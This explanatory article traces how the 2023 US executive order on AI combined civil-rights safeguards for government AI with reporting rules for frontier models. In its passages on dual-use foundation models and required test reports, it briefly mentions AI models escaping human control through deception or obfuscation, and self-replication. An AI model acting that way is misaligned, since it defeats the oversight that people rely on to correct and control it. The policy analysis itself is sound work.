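# How the 2023 US executive order on AI combined civil-rights and frontier-risk agendas

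## What was Executive Order 14110?

Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was a directive that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 to set US federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, just under fifteen months later. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), fills 36 pages. Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*. Stanford University's AI institute made a finer count in *By the Numbers* (Stanford HAI, 2023) and found 150 requirements.

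Executive Order 14110 combined two agendas that seldom appear in the same document, frontier risk and civil rights. In section 4.2, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on the most powerful AI models they were training or planned to train. Until Commerce settled on a better test, this requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. In section 7, he told the Secretary of Labor to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development to publish guidance on discrimination in tenant-screening software. The Secretary of Health and Human Services had to plan for how states use algorithms in public benefits, including ways to appeal a denial to a human reviewer.

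One provision concerned a handful of companies and models they mostly had not built yet, and the other concerned people applying for a job, an apartment or public benefits. The order's frontier-risk half consists of the provisions on severe dangers from the most capable models. Its civil-rights half consists of the provisions on discrimination, equity and people's rights, including those that led to rules on the government's own AI.

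The frontier-risk half uses two technical terms. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that can be put to many different uses, such as the models behind chatbots. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The figure of 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, and a machine doing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to perform that many. Regulators like the measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

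### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, mostly to federal officials. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report to Congress, explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute grants a general power to issue one. Presidents have nonetheless issued them since George Washington. Courts accept the practice as long as the authority for each order comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress.

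President Harry Truman failed to meet that condition in 1952. During the Korean War, he ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not halt production. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court held that Truman had no such power and had in effect tried to make law. Courts still use the framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Under it, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Jackson called the area in between, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, a "zone of twilight".

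Biden's instructions on AI needed different kinds of legal authority. He could easily tell a cabinet secretary to write guidance, since the secretary works for the president and the laws in question already existed. To make private companies hand over information, he relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on industrial readiness for national defense. Richards uses the same law as an example of power that Congress has delegated. It lets the president give defense contracts priority and allocate materials, and Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic. On the Biden administration's reading, the DPA put the AI reporting rule in Jackson's strongest category. That reading could have been wrong, and if a company had sued, a court would have had to decide whether the Act authorized the rule.

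The civil-rights half contained no comparable demand on private companies, and it did not make any new kind of discrimination illegal. Much of section 7 is about "unlawful discrimination", meaning conduct that laws such as the Fair Housing Act already prohibited. Under section 13, the order also creates no right that a person could enforce in court. A renter wrongly rejected by a screening program could sue under the Fair Housing Act, if the facts fit, but not under the order. Biden also could not fund this work by order alone, because an executive order cannot draw money from the Treasury beyond what Congress has appropriated, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) points out. Axios, covering the signing, concluded that legislation "with teeth" would have to come from Congress.

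The order was also limited by its definition of "agency" in section 3(a), which excludes the independent regulatory agencies that Congress set up to work at some distance from the president. Those listed in *Title 44* of the U.S. Code include the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the National Labor Relations Board and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Biden "encouraged" these bodies to act rather than commanding them. In one sentence of section 7.3, on housing, the Secretary of Housing and Urban Development "shall" issue guidance on tenant screening, while the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to" do so.

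This weakened the civil-rights half more than the frontier-risk half. Independent regulators oversee much of lending, housing finance and consumer protection, where many automated decisions about people are made. The reporting rule for large models went through the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president.

Presidents had long left independent agencies outside this sort of supervision. McGuireWoods' *Executive order extends unprecedented supervision to independent agencies*, a law firm's briefing, traces the habit partly to *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. In February 2025, however, Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant regulations for White House review (Federal Register, 2025), and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme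 Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now likely fire the members of dozens of commissions at will, though the Court kept the protections for the Federal Reserve's governors. A president drafting Biden's order today could probably require independent agencies to do many of the things that Biden only encouraged them to do.

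An executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it to. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a rule that federal contractors must tell their workers they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001 and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Two weeks after Executive Order 14110 was signed, Stanford HAI suspected that the White House had set tight deadlines partly because a new president might revoke it. However, actions that officials take under an order can outlast it for a while. The rules on government AI that resulted from Executive Order 14110 remained in place until April 2025, when the Trump administration replaced them.

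### The eight principles

Section 2 lists eight principles for agencies to follow when carrying out the rest of the order. The principles roughly match the order's main sections, and only half of them belong to either the civil-rights or the frontier-risk agenda.

| Principle | What it covers | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Testing AI systems before use; biological, cyber and infrastructure risks; labels for AI-made content | Frontier-risk half |
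| Innovation and competition | Research, training, foreign talent, intellectual property, fair markets | Neither |
| Workers | Job training, collective bargaining, limits on workplace surveillance | Neither |
| Equity and civil rights | Discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing, healthcare and justice | Civil-rights half |
| Consumers | Fraud, bias and other harms in areas such as healthcare, credit and education | Civil-rights half |
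| Privacy | Collection and use of personal data | Neither |
| Government use of AI | Risks from the government's own systems; skilled staff | Civil-rights half |
| International leadership | Common approaches with allies and other countries | Neither |

This sorting is approximate. The principle on workers mentions rights, the one on privacy mentions civil liberties, and labeling an AI-generated picture has little to do with either severe danger or discrimination. The number of principles also doesn't show how much work each one produced. In Stanford HAI's count, the topic with the most requirements, at 21, was hiring and retaining AI specialists in government, which is neither a civil-rights measure nor a frontier-risk one.

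In section 10, Biden gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 150 days to set minimum safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, which is why government use of AI belongs in the civil-rights half of the order. OMB is the White House office that oversees the federal budget and issues binding management rules to agencies, so it is one of the few offices through which a president can change how the whole executive branch works. The suggested safeguards included checking the quality of data, telling people when AI is in use, offering human review of adverse decisions, and "assessing and mitigating disparate impacts".

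Biden's order uses the term "disparate impact" without defining it. Disparate impact is a legal theory under which a practice can count as discrimination because of its unequal effects, without proof that anyone intended them. Suppose a landlord's software rejects every applicant with an eviction record and doesn't consider race. If such records are twice as common among Black applicants as among white ones, the software will reject Black applicants at twice the rate. A disparate-impact claim starts from that gap. The theory matters for AI because a statistical model has no motives to prove, and because it can pick up a stand-in for race or sex from data that mention neither.

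### Two kinds of worry

The civil-rights half of the order responded to researchers and civil-rights groups who worried about decisions that software was already making, such as ranking job applicants, flagging benefits claims as suspicious or estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending. A program that learned from records of past unequal treatment may repeat the pattern at scale while appearing neutral. The people affected often do not know that a program was involved or how to contest the result. Critics tend to ask for tests of unequal outcomes, notice to those affected and a human being to appeal to, and the order included all three. Axios credited Representative Yvette Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill on automated decisions, with helping to lay the groundwork for some of the order's language.

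The order's frontier-risk half reflected the concerns of researchers who worried about what more capable models might soon make possible. These concerns are clearest in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the type of model that companies had to report on. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The Federal Register text gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses. People with these concerns want models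 tested for dangerous abilities and guarded against theft before release. Stanford HAI read the number of requirements on these subjects as a sign of rising concern about longer-term security risks, above all bioweapons.

The two groups were asking the government to look at different things. A biased tenant-screening program can be small and cheap and fall far below the reporting threshold, while a model that could help someone build a weapon might never be used to screen tenants. The evidence also differed, since Biden could write that "we have seen what happens" when AI deepens bias. The provisions on dangerous models use words like "potential" and "could" because the case for them in 2023 rested largely on where the technology seemed to be heading.

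The order's civil-rights and frontier-risk agendas overlapped in places. Its definition of red-teaming, which is structured testing to find an AI system's flaws, covers "harmful or discriminatory outputs" along with unforeseen behavior and misuse, so the same method could in principle serve both. But the main provisions were separate. Companies reported to the Commerce Department under the Defense Production Act, while the Office of Management and Budget set the safeguards for government AI, so a later president could drop one set of provisions and keep the other.

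### Timeline

- **October 2022:** The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy publishes the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding set of principles that the civil-rights half later drew on.
- **January 2023:** The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, releases its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI.
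- **16 February 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14091 on racial equity, which the AI order cites as a foundation.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **28 January 2024:** The deadline arrives for Commerce to require reports from developers of the largest models.
- **28 March 2024:** OMB issues memorandum M-24-10, with rules for federal agencies' own use of AI.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes the order on his first day back in office.

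## How did the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights feed into the order?

Many of the safeguards that Biden told OMB to require for government AI came from the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, had published this white paper a year before the order. Friedler and Selbst (2025) trace its history in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist, co-wrote the Blueprint while working at OSTP and contributed to OMB's 2024 memo, which set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. She is therefore well informed about this history but hardly neutral.

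### Where the principles came from

In February 2014, a coalition of civil-rights groups published *Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data*. "Big data" was then the usual term for much of what people now call AI. The groups asked for fairness, personal control over information and protection from inaccurate data. President Barack Obama's OSTP warned that year that big data could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in areas such as housing, credit and employment.

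Later in 2014, researchers held their first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Two of the speakers, David Robinson and Harlan Yu, had been technical advisers on the civil-rights principles, so advocates and researchers were in contact almost from the start.

The subject became famous in May 2016, when the news organization ProPublica examined a score that courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. It found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. The company behind the software replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Computer scientists soon proved that an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards when two groups reoffend at different rates, so asking for a "fair" algorithm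 does not specify which standard it should meet.

Friedler and other researchers drew up principles for accountable algorithms in 2016, along with a "social impact statement" for reporting on them. Many more lists followed, including IBM's in 2017, Google's in 2018 and one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that more than forty countries signed in 2019. In December 2020, Trump set out nine principles for the government's own use of AI in Executive Order 13960, which Biden never rescinded. A 2019 review of 84 lists found that transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half. An agency official who agreed with all five would still not have known how to put them into practice.

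### Five principles without legal force

OSTP announced its own effort in October 2021, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022), a notice from a privacy-advocacy group. It released the Blueprint on 4 October 2022, with five principles:

- **Safe and effective systems:** Developers should consult affected communities, test a system before use and keep monitoring it.
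- **Algorithmic discrimination protections:** Systems should not discriminate, and designers should use representative data and guard against stand-ins for traits such as race.
- **Data privacy:** People should have protection from abusive data practices and a say in how others use their data.
- **Notice and explanation:** People should know when an automated system is in use and how it affects them.
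- **Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback:** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can fix a problem.

The Blueprint's principles are close to those in earlier lists. The newer part was a long technical companion, in which OSTP described practices for achieving each principle. Those practices later reappeared in the 2024 memo.

A disclaimer at the front of OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) describes it as a white paper that is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". Companies and federal agencies could therefore ignore it until its measures became law. When OSTP launched the document, it suggested that parents could use it as a list of questions for school administrators, and that policymakers could "codify these measures into law".

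### The campaign to make it binding

On 16 February 2023, Biden took a step in that direction with Executive Order 14091, which dealt with racial equity across the federal government. The White House's *EO 14091* (2024), the official reprint, says that underserved communities still faced "significant barriers" that the government had a responsibility to remove. Biden told agencies to design, buy and use AI in ways that advance equity. He also defined "algorithmic discrimination" to include unjustified differences in impact as well as in treatment, a definition OMB later used in its 2024 memo. The order did not include the Blueprint's detailed practices.

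OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew far more public attention to AI. In May 2023, the White House said that OMB would publish draft guidance on the government's use of AI. In July, it said that Biden was preparing an executive order. Civil-rights groups wanted the order to give the Blueprint legal force.

On 3 August, the Center for American Progress (2023), a progressive think tank, wrote to Biden with eight other groups, including the NAACP, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and the Center for Democracy & Technology. They asked him to make the Blueprint binding on federal agencies, contractors and recipients of federal grants. Agencies and contractors would have to stop using any system that did not comply, with no exemption for law enforcement or national security. Agencies would submit plans within 90 days and comply fully within a year, and a body such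 as a new White House council would coordinate the work. The groups also wanted "data minimization", with agencies and contractors generally collecting only the data they need to provide a service. Their evidence of harm included ProPublica's article from seven years earlier.

The Center for American Progress (2023) sent a second letter on 5 September with many more signatories, including large unions such as the Service Employees International Union. One copy lists 63 names, consistent with the "more than 60" in Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023), but Access Now's *White House Executive Order on AI*, a statement from one of the signatories, gives the number as over 65. The letter kept the main demands: coverage of contractors and grantees, no exemptions, the same deadlines, new regulations to implement the Blueprint's goals, and data minimization. It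 dropped the proposed council and placed more emphasis on two of the five principles, safety and freedom from algorithmic discrimination.

Both sets of signatories knew that OMB was working on guidance but did not want Biden to leave the job to OMB. In September they wrote that they "would not consider it sufficient" to include the Blueprint in that guidance. They also would not accept an instruction to assess AI tools under the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

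On 11 October, sixteen Democratic members of Congress also called for the five principles to bind agencies whenever they develop, purchase, fund, deploy or regulate automated systems that could affect people's rights (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2023). The announcement cited the case of a Black woman whom police had wrongly arrested for robbery and carjacking, while she was eight months pregnant, after a false facial-recognition match.

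### From the Blueprint to the 2024 memo

Biden gave the campaigners part of what they wanted, but he did not declare the Blueprint binding. In section 10.1(b)(iv) of the order (Federal Register, 2023), he told OMB to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. These were to include, "where appropriate", six practices "derived from" the Blueprint and the NIST framework: public consultation, data checks, action against disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination, notice, continuous monitoring of systems in use, and human review.

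Four of the Blueprint's principles are recognizable in the list. For example, consultation and monitoring fall under "safe and effective systems", and human review falls under "human alternatives". Nothing in the list corresponds to data privacy.

OMB's director, Shalanda Young, then had to decide which AI uses the practices would cover. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) created the category "rights-impacting AI". Its three parts follow the Blueprint's scope, which OSTP had summed up as "rights, opportunities, or access".

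| | Blueprint (2022) | Rights-impacting AI in the 2024 memo |
|---|---|---|
| **Rights** | Civil rights, civil liberties and privacy, including speech, voting, and protection from discrimination, excessive punishment and unlawful surveillance | The same items, plus human autonomy |
| **Opportunities** | Education, housing, credit, employment and other programs | The same items, plus insurance |
| **Access** | Healthcare, financial services, safety, social services, honest information about goods and services, government benefits | Healthcare, financial services, public housing, social services, transportation, essential goods and services |
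| **How strong the effect must be** | The system could "meaningfully impact" individuals or communities | The output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific individual or entity, with a legal or similarly significant effect |

The first three rows are too alike for coincidence to be a plausible explanation. The last row shows where OMB narrowed the test. Suppose a caseworker considers a fraud score as one of ten factors in deciding a benefits claim. The score could meaningfully affect the claimant, which meets the Blueprint's test, but it may not be a principal basis for the decision, which OMB requires.

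In the practices, OMB again copied some of the Blueprint's wording and adjusted some of it. OSTP and OMB both wrote that testing "should follow domain-specific best practices, when available", and that test conditions "should mirror as closely as possible" those in which people will use the system. Both also wanted testers to consider the people involved as well as the technology. But OSTP had written only that systems "should" undergo extensive testing, while OMB wrote that agencies "must" test adequately. OSTP listed "not deploying the system" as one possible outcome, whereas OMB told agencies that they should not use the AI unless tests show that it will achieve its expected benefits and that they can sufficiently reduce the risks.

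OMB also added an instruction for agencies that cannot see the code or data of the AI they buy. They can query the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. OSTP had wanted developers to compare a system with the existing procedure, treating human performance as the minimum to beat. OMB left this comparison out of the testing passage and put a looser version in the impact assessment that agencies must write.

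OMB made the Blueprint's provision on human fallback binding but softened its wording. The Blueprint had called for "timely human consideration and remedy by a fallback and escalation system" when a system fails, makes an error, or has effects that someone wants to contest. The OMB memo required agencies to provide "timely human consideration and potential remedy, if appropriate" to people who want to contest the AI's negative impacts on them, but only "where practicable". These qualifiers gave agencies considerable discretion, though agencies now had to justify not offering human review, which the Blueprint had not required.

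### How much did the Blueprint matter?

Biden named the Blueprint and NIST's framework as sources for the practices, and Friedler and Selbst argue that the Blueprint shaped them more. Their reason is that NIST's framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and leaves each organization to decide which risks matter and how much of them to accept. An organization with a high tolerance for risk could follow the framework and do little or nothing. In the memo, OMB instead named the effects that agencies must guard against, such as lost access to housing or healthcare, and took the list from the Blueprint.

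This argument is convincing about the memo's scope, and anyone can check the matching text without relying on Friedler's memory. It is less convincing about individual practices, since many documents besides the Blueprint recommend monitoring and testing. Young also pointed agencies to the Blueprint and the NIST framework for further good practices.

It is less clear whether the order was the reason the memo drew on the Blueprint. OMB had to write guidance on government AI anyway, because Congress had twice told it to. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to take public input and issue guidance that addressed bias, among other things. When OMB had still not done so by 2022, Congress repeated the instruction in the Advancing American AI Act and told OMB to consider the principles in Trump's 2020 order.

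These laws also gave the memo much of its legal force. One public commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make agencies stop using AI that broke its rules. OMB based its reply, in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), on the two acts and its older authority over government information technology. The acts also gave the memo a wider reach than the order. Biden's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators, but the definition Congress used in the acts included them, so the memo covered their own use of AI.

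The Blueprint's language probably reached the memo mainly through the people drafting it, including Friedler, and only partly through Biden's instruction. Vice President Kamala Harris announced a 26-page draft on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, so OMB had clearly been writing it for some time. Young also cited both acts in the draft alongside the order. It is difficult to tell how much the campaign letters changed, because the White House had promised the draft in May, before either letter.

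However, neither act explains why the memo reads like the Blueprint. The first became law almost two years before the Blueprint existed, and in the second Congress pointed to Trump's principles, which do not mention equity. OMB had to write a memo because of the acts, but the Blueprint explains much of its content. The order added a 150-day deadline and a public instruction from the president to use the Blueprint. That instruction would have made it awkward for OMB to weaken the parts based on the Blueprint during the comment period.

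Data privacy is the clearest case where the Blueprint had little influence. Privacy is one of the rights in the memo's definition of rights-impacting AI, but the memo contains no set of practices to match the Blueprint's privacy principle. Young excluded problems common to all software, and the memo's definition of risk leaves out privacy risks from the data that AI systems learn from or take in. Friedler and Selbst offer two explanations. The first, which they call anecdotal, is that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already did everything necessary. The second is that one office within OMB handles privacy and a different one led the work on the memo.

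Biden dealt with privacy separately, in section 9 of the order. He told OMB to examine the personal information that agencies buy from data brokers and to ask the public how agencies could improve their privacy assessments. He also ordered research and guidelines on privacy-protecting technology. These measures did not include the data-minimization standards that the groups had requested.

### What did not reach private companies

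OSTP wrote the Blueprint for "both public and private sector contexts", but Biden limited the clause based on it to "Government uses of AI". A bank, landlord or employer that used a scoring program therefore had no new duty under section 10 to test it for bias, tell people about it or offer them a human reviewer. The clause would have some effect on companies that sold AI to the government, because agencies had to apply the practices to systems they bought as well as those they built. These companies could still sell the same products to private customers without those checks.

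The memo mostly left out contractors and grantees too, although both letters had called for including them. It applied to AI that a contractor ran on an agency's behalf, but not to software that the contractor used to hire its own staff. Commenters asked OMB to cover state and local governments that run federally funded programs, but OMB answered that federal financial assistance was outside the memo's scope. A state could therefore use federal money to run a benefits algorithm without following the minimum practices.

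The groups got more of what they wanted on law enforcement than on national security. OMB covered law enforcement, with some exceptions, but Biden excluded AI in national security systems in section 10.1(i) of the order and left it to a separate memorandum.

Some campaigners had hoped that rules for government would influence companies indirectly. In a Center for American Progress press release accompanying the August letter, Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology predicted that responsible government use would "serve as a model for the private sector". Following that model would be voluntary for companies, as following the Blueprint was.

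## How did catastrophic risk get into the same order?

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* says little about severe dangers from general-purpose models. OSTP published it eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the executive order a year later, Biden told companies to report the results of any tests of whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or could copy themselves. A few people in the White House had expected much more capable models since 2021. After ChatGPT, the president and much of Congress began to pay attention too.

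### The White House before and after ChatGPT

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor, joined the White House in 2021 and became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in late 2025, he said that he and a few colleagues had arrived convinced that computing power would determine progress in AI. They relied on "scaling laws", which are patterns in how much a model improves when developers train it with more computing power. Dario Amodei and others who later founded the AI company Anthropic had published research on these in 2020. Buchanan's group spent 2021 and 2022 working to limit exports of advanced chips to China. The administration announced the limits in October 2022, the same month as the Blueprint.

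The Biden administration was therefore already working on AI and civil rights through OSTP and, separately, on AI and national security through Buchanan's group. The group was mainly concerned with competition with China rather than human extinction. But the idea that computing power predicts what a model can do also underlies the order's reporting threshold.

The president came to the subject later. In *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, Levy (2024) describes how Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, took a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show Biden what AI could do. Levy attributes the order to the shock of ChatGPT. That is plausible for the frontier-risk half, but much of the civil-rights half originated earlier, in the Blueprint and in Congress's instructions to OMB.

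On 4 May 2023, Vice President Harris and senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. Biden dropped in and told them, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger", according to the Associated Press' *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks*. The White House's summary (2023) listed risks to civil rights, privacy and jobs alongside risks to safety and security. Officials asked the companies to act consistently with the Blueprint. The group also discussed openness with policymakers, ways to test models, and protection against attackers, all of which the order's reporting rule later covered.

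### The Senate hearings and the extinction statement

Less than two weeks later, on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. In July, Amodei warned the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing system in September. Their plan, as described in Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*, would create a federal body to register companies developing models like ChatGPT, issue licenses and collect data on harmful incidents. Biden's order required reports from some of the same companies but did not require them to get permission to build anything.

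On 30 May, between the two hearings, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, as did leading academic researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their signatures made it harder for politicians to dismiss extinction as a worry held only by people outside the industry.

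It is hard to show that the statement changed the order. The White House was already discussing dangerous models with the companies before the statement appeared. When ChinaTalk asked Buchanan how different groups had started paying attention to AI, he mentioned the scaling research, OpenAI's GPT-3 and ChatGPT models, and a New York Times article by Kevin Roose, but not the statement. By November, Harris referred in a speech to the "existential threats of AI", so such language had at least become acceptable for a vice president.

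### The voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, according to AGORA's archive copy of the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Officials called the commitments a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

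The commitments had a narrow scope. JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI*, a legal summary of the July round, notes that they applied to generative models more powerful than the best then available. They also imposed no binding duties. Biden made parts of them mandatory three months after the first round:

| Voluntary commitment | What the order required of companies |
|---|---|
| Test systems before release, partly through independent experts | Report test results to the government |
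| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Report who owns and holds the weights, and how the company protects them |
| Share information on managing risks with governments, other companies, researchers and civil society | Report to the government only |
| Help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities | Nothing comparable |
| Develop ways to show users that content is AI-generated | Nothing comparable; federal agencies worked on labeling |
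| Publish reports on what systems can do, their limits and their proper uses | Nothing comparable |
| Research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy | Nothing comparable |
| Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | Nothing comparable |

The order codified two of the July commitments and part of a third, though Roll Call's report on the signing said that it "codifies" the commitments without that qualification. Buchanan gave some of the reasons the order didn't codify the rest in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), a podcast transcript. He said the administration had no authority to make companies disclose information about their models to the public or watermark AI-generated content.

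Even on testing, the order's text only required companies to report results. Until NIST wrote testing guidance, they had to include the results of "any" relevant testing they had conducted, which left them free to decide how much testing to do. Buchanan described a stronger duty when he said that Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests".

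The July text on OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* lists subjects that companies should consider in red-teaming, including biological risks, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication, and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats the wording. Biden's interim list of test results that companies had to report also covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication, but it leaves out bias and discrimination, an omission that matters a great deal for the relationship between the order's two halves.

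The companies had accepted a single testing program that covered both agendas, but Biden made only the frontier-risk part mandatory. The most likely reason is that he was relying on a national-defense statute, and a biological weapon is easier to connect to national defense than a biased answer about job applicants. The drafters did not explain the omission publicly, so this is an inference. NIST could have brought bias back in through its guidance, because the order's definition of red-teaming includes tests for discriminatory outputs.

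### Who wrote the order

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the work, with Buchanan as the main AI specialist. Buchanan called Elizabeth Kelly, an economic-policy aide who later led the AI Safety Institute, "a key partner in the executive order". Three months after the signing, Reed also convened the council of senior officials to review agencies' progress, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

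Drafting followed months of meetings. Fortune (2023) reported that Biden's Cabinet and his science advisory council each discussed AI at two meetings. On the Thursday before the signing, Biden went through the order with aides in the Oval Office for 70 minutes, in a meeting planned for 30. Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order* reports that former president Barack Obama also helped by talking to AI companies, advocacy groups and academics.

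In the best-known story about the drafting, Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, a film whose villain is a rogue AI, with Reed at Camp David. Fortune (2023) wrote that the film "helped inspire" the order. Reed himself said only that if Biden had not already been concerned, "he saw plenty more to worry about". The film may have added to a worry that Biden had already expressed to the company heads in May.

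Two days after the signing, Vice President Harris gave the fullest official argument for handling both kinds of risk together. She delivered *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) in London on the opening day of the British government's two-day summit on AI safety. She began with cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, then described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She argued that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". A White House background note, preserved by the American Presidency Project (2023), lists defining AI safety this way as one of the speech's three goals.

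Her argument is about what deserves the government's attention. It gives a reason to act on both kinds of harm, but it does not show that they share causes or remedies.

Buchanan described the order as a continuation of earlier work. In December 2024, an interviewer told him that a panelist thought the Blueprint and the order seemed to come from a different administration than Biden's later national-security memorandum on AI. "It was written by the same people", Buchanan replied, in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He said the order had made much of the Blueprint's vision more concrete. His claim about authorship is only loosely true, since he credited the Blueprint to Alondra Nelson and her team at OSTP. He also said the order covered national security only to a limited extent, which suggests that he did not see it mainly as a document about catastrophic risk.

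### The dispute over RAND

In December 2023, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does extensive research for the US government, had helped draft the order. DailyAI's summary of the report, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), connected RAND's work to the reporting requirements and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members worry that AI could cause human extinction. RAND had received large sums from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the movement and funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

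In the sharpest accusation, an AI researcher quoted by Politico said RAND had stopped giving technical assistance and become an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions. Liberty Nation, a conservative commentary site, repeated the claim. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, defended its role, saying that researching important topics and sharing the results was ordinary work for a think tank.

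Good Ventures' own record, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, lists a $10.5 million gift to RAND in October 2023. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend it as he chose and divided it among projects that included technology-policy training and a center for research on China. Because Biden signed the order that month, the gift probably paid for little or none of the drafting help, though Open Philanthropy had also supported RAND in April.

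Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny brought in Buchanan from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology while working in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022. Matheny had founded that center, and Open Philanthropy provided almost all of its money. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. Republican Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that staff hired through such arrangements might be serving their organizations' funders.

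Buchanan replied to the Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper cautioned that ties to a think tank do not prove that its donors dictated anyone's views, because donors often support people who already agree with them. Its main example of Buchanan's influence was the chip controls, not the executive order.

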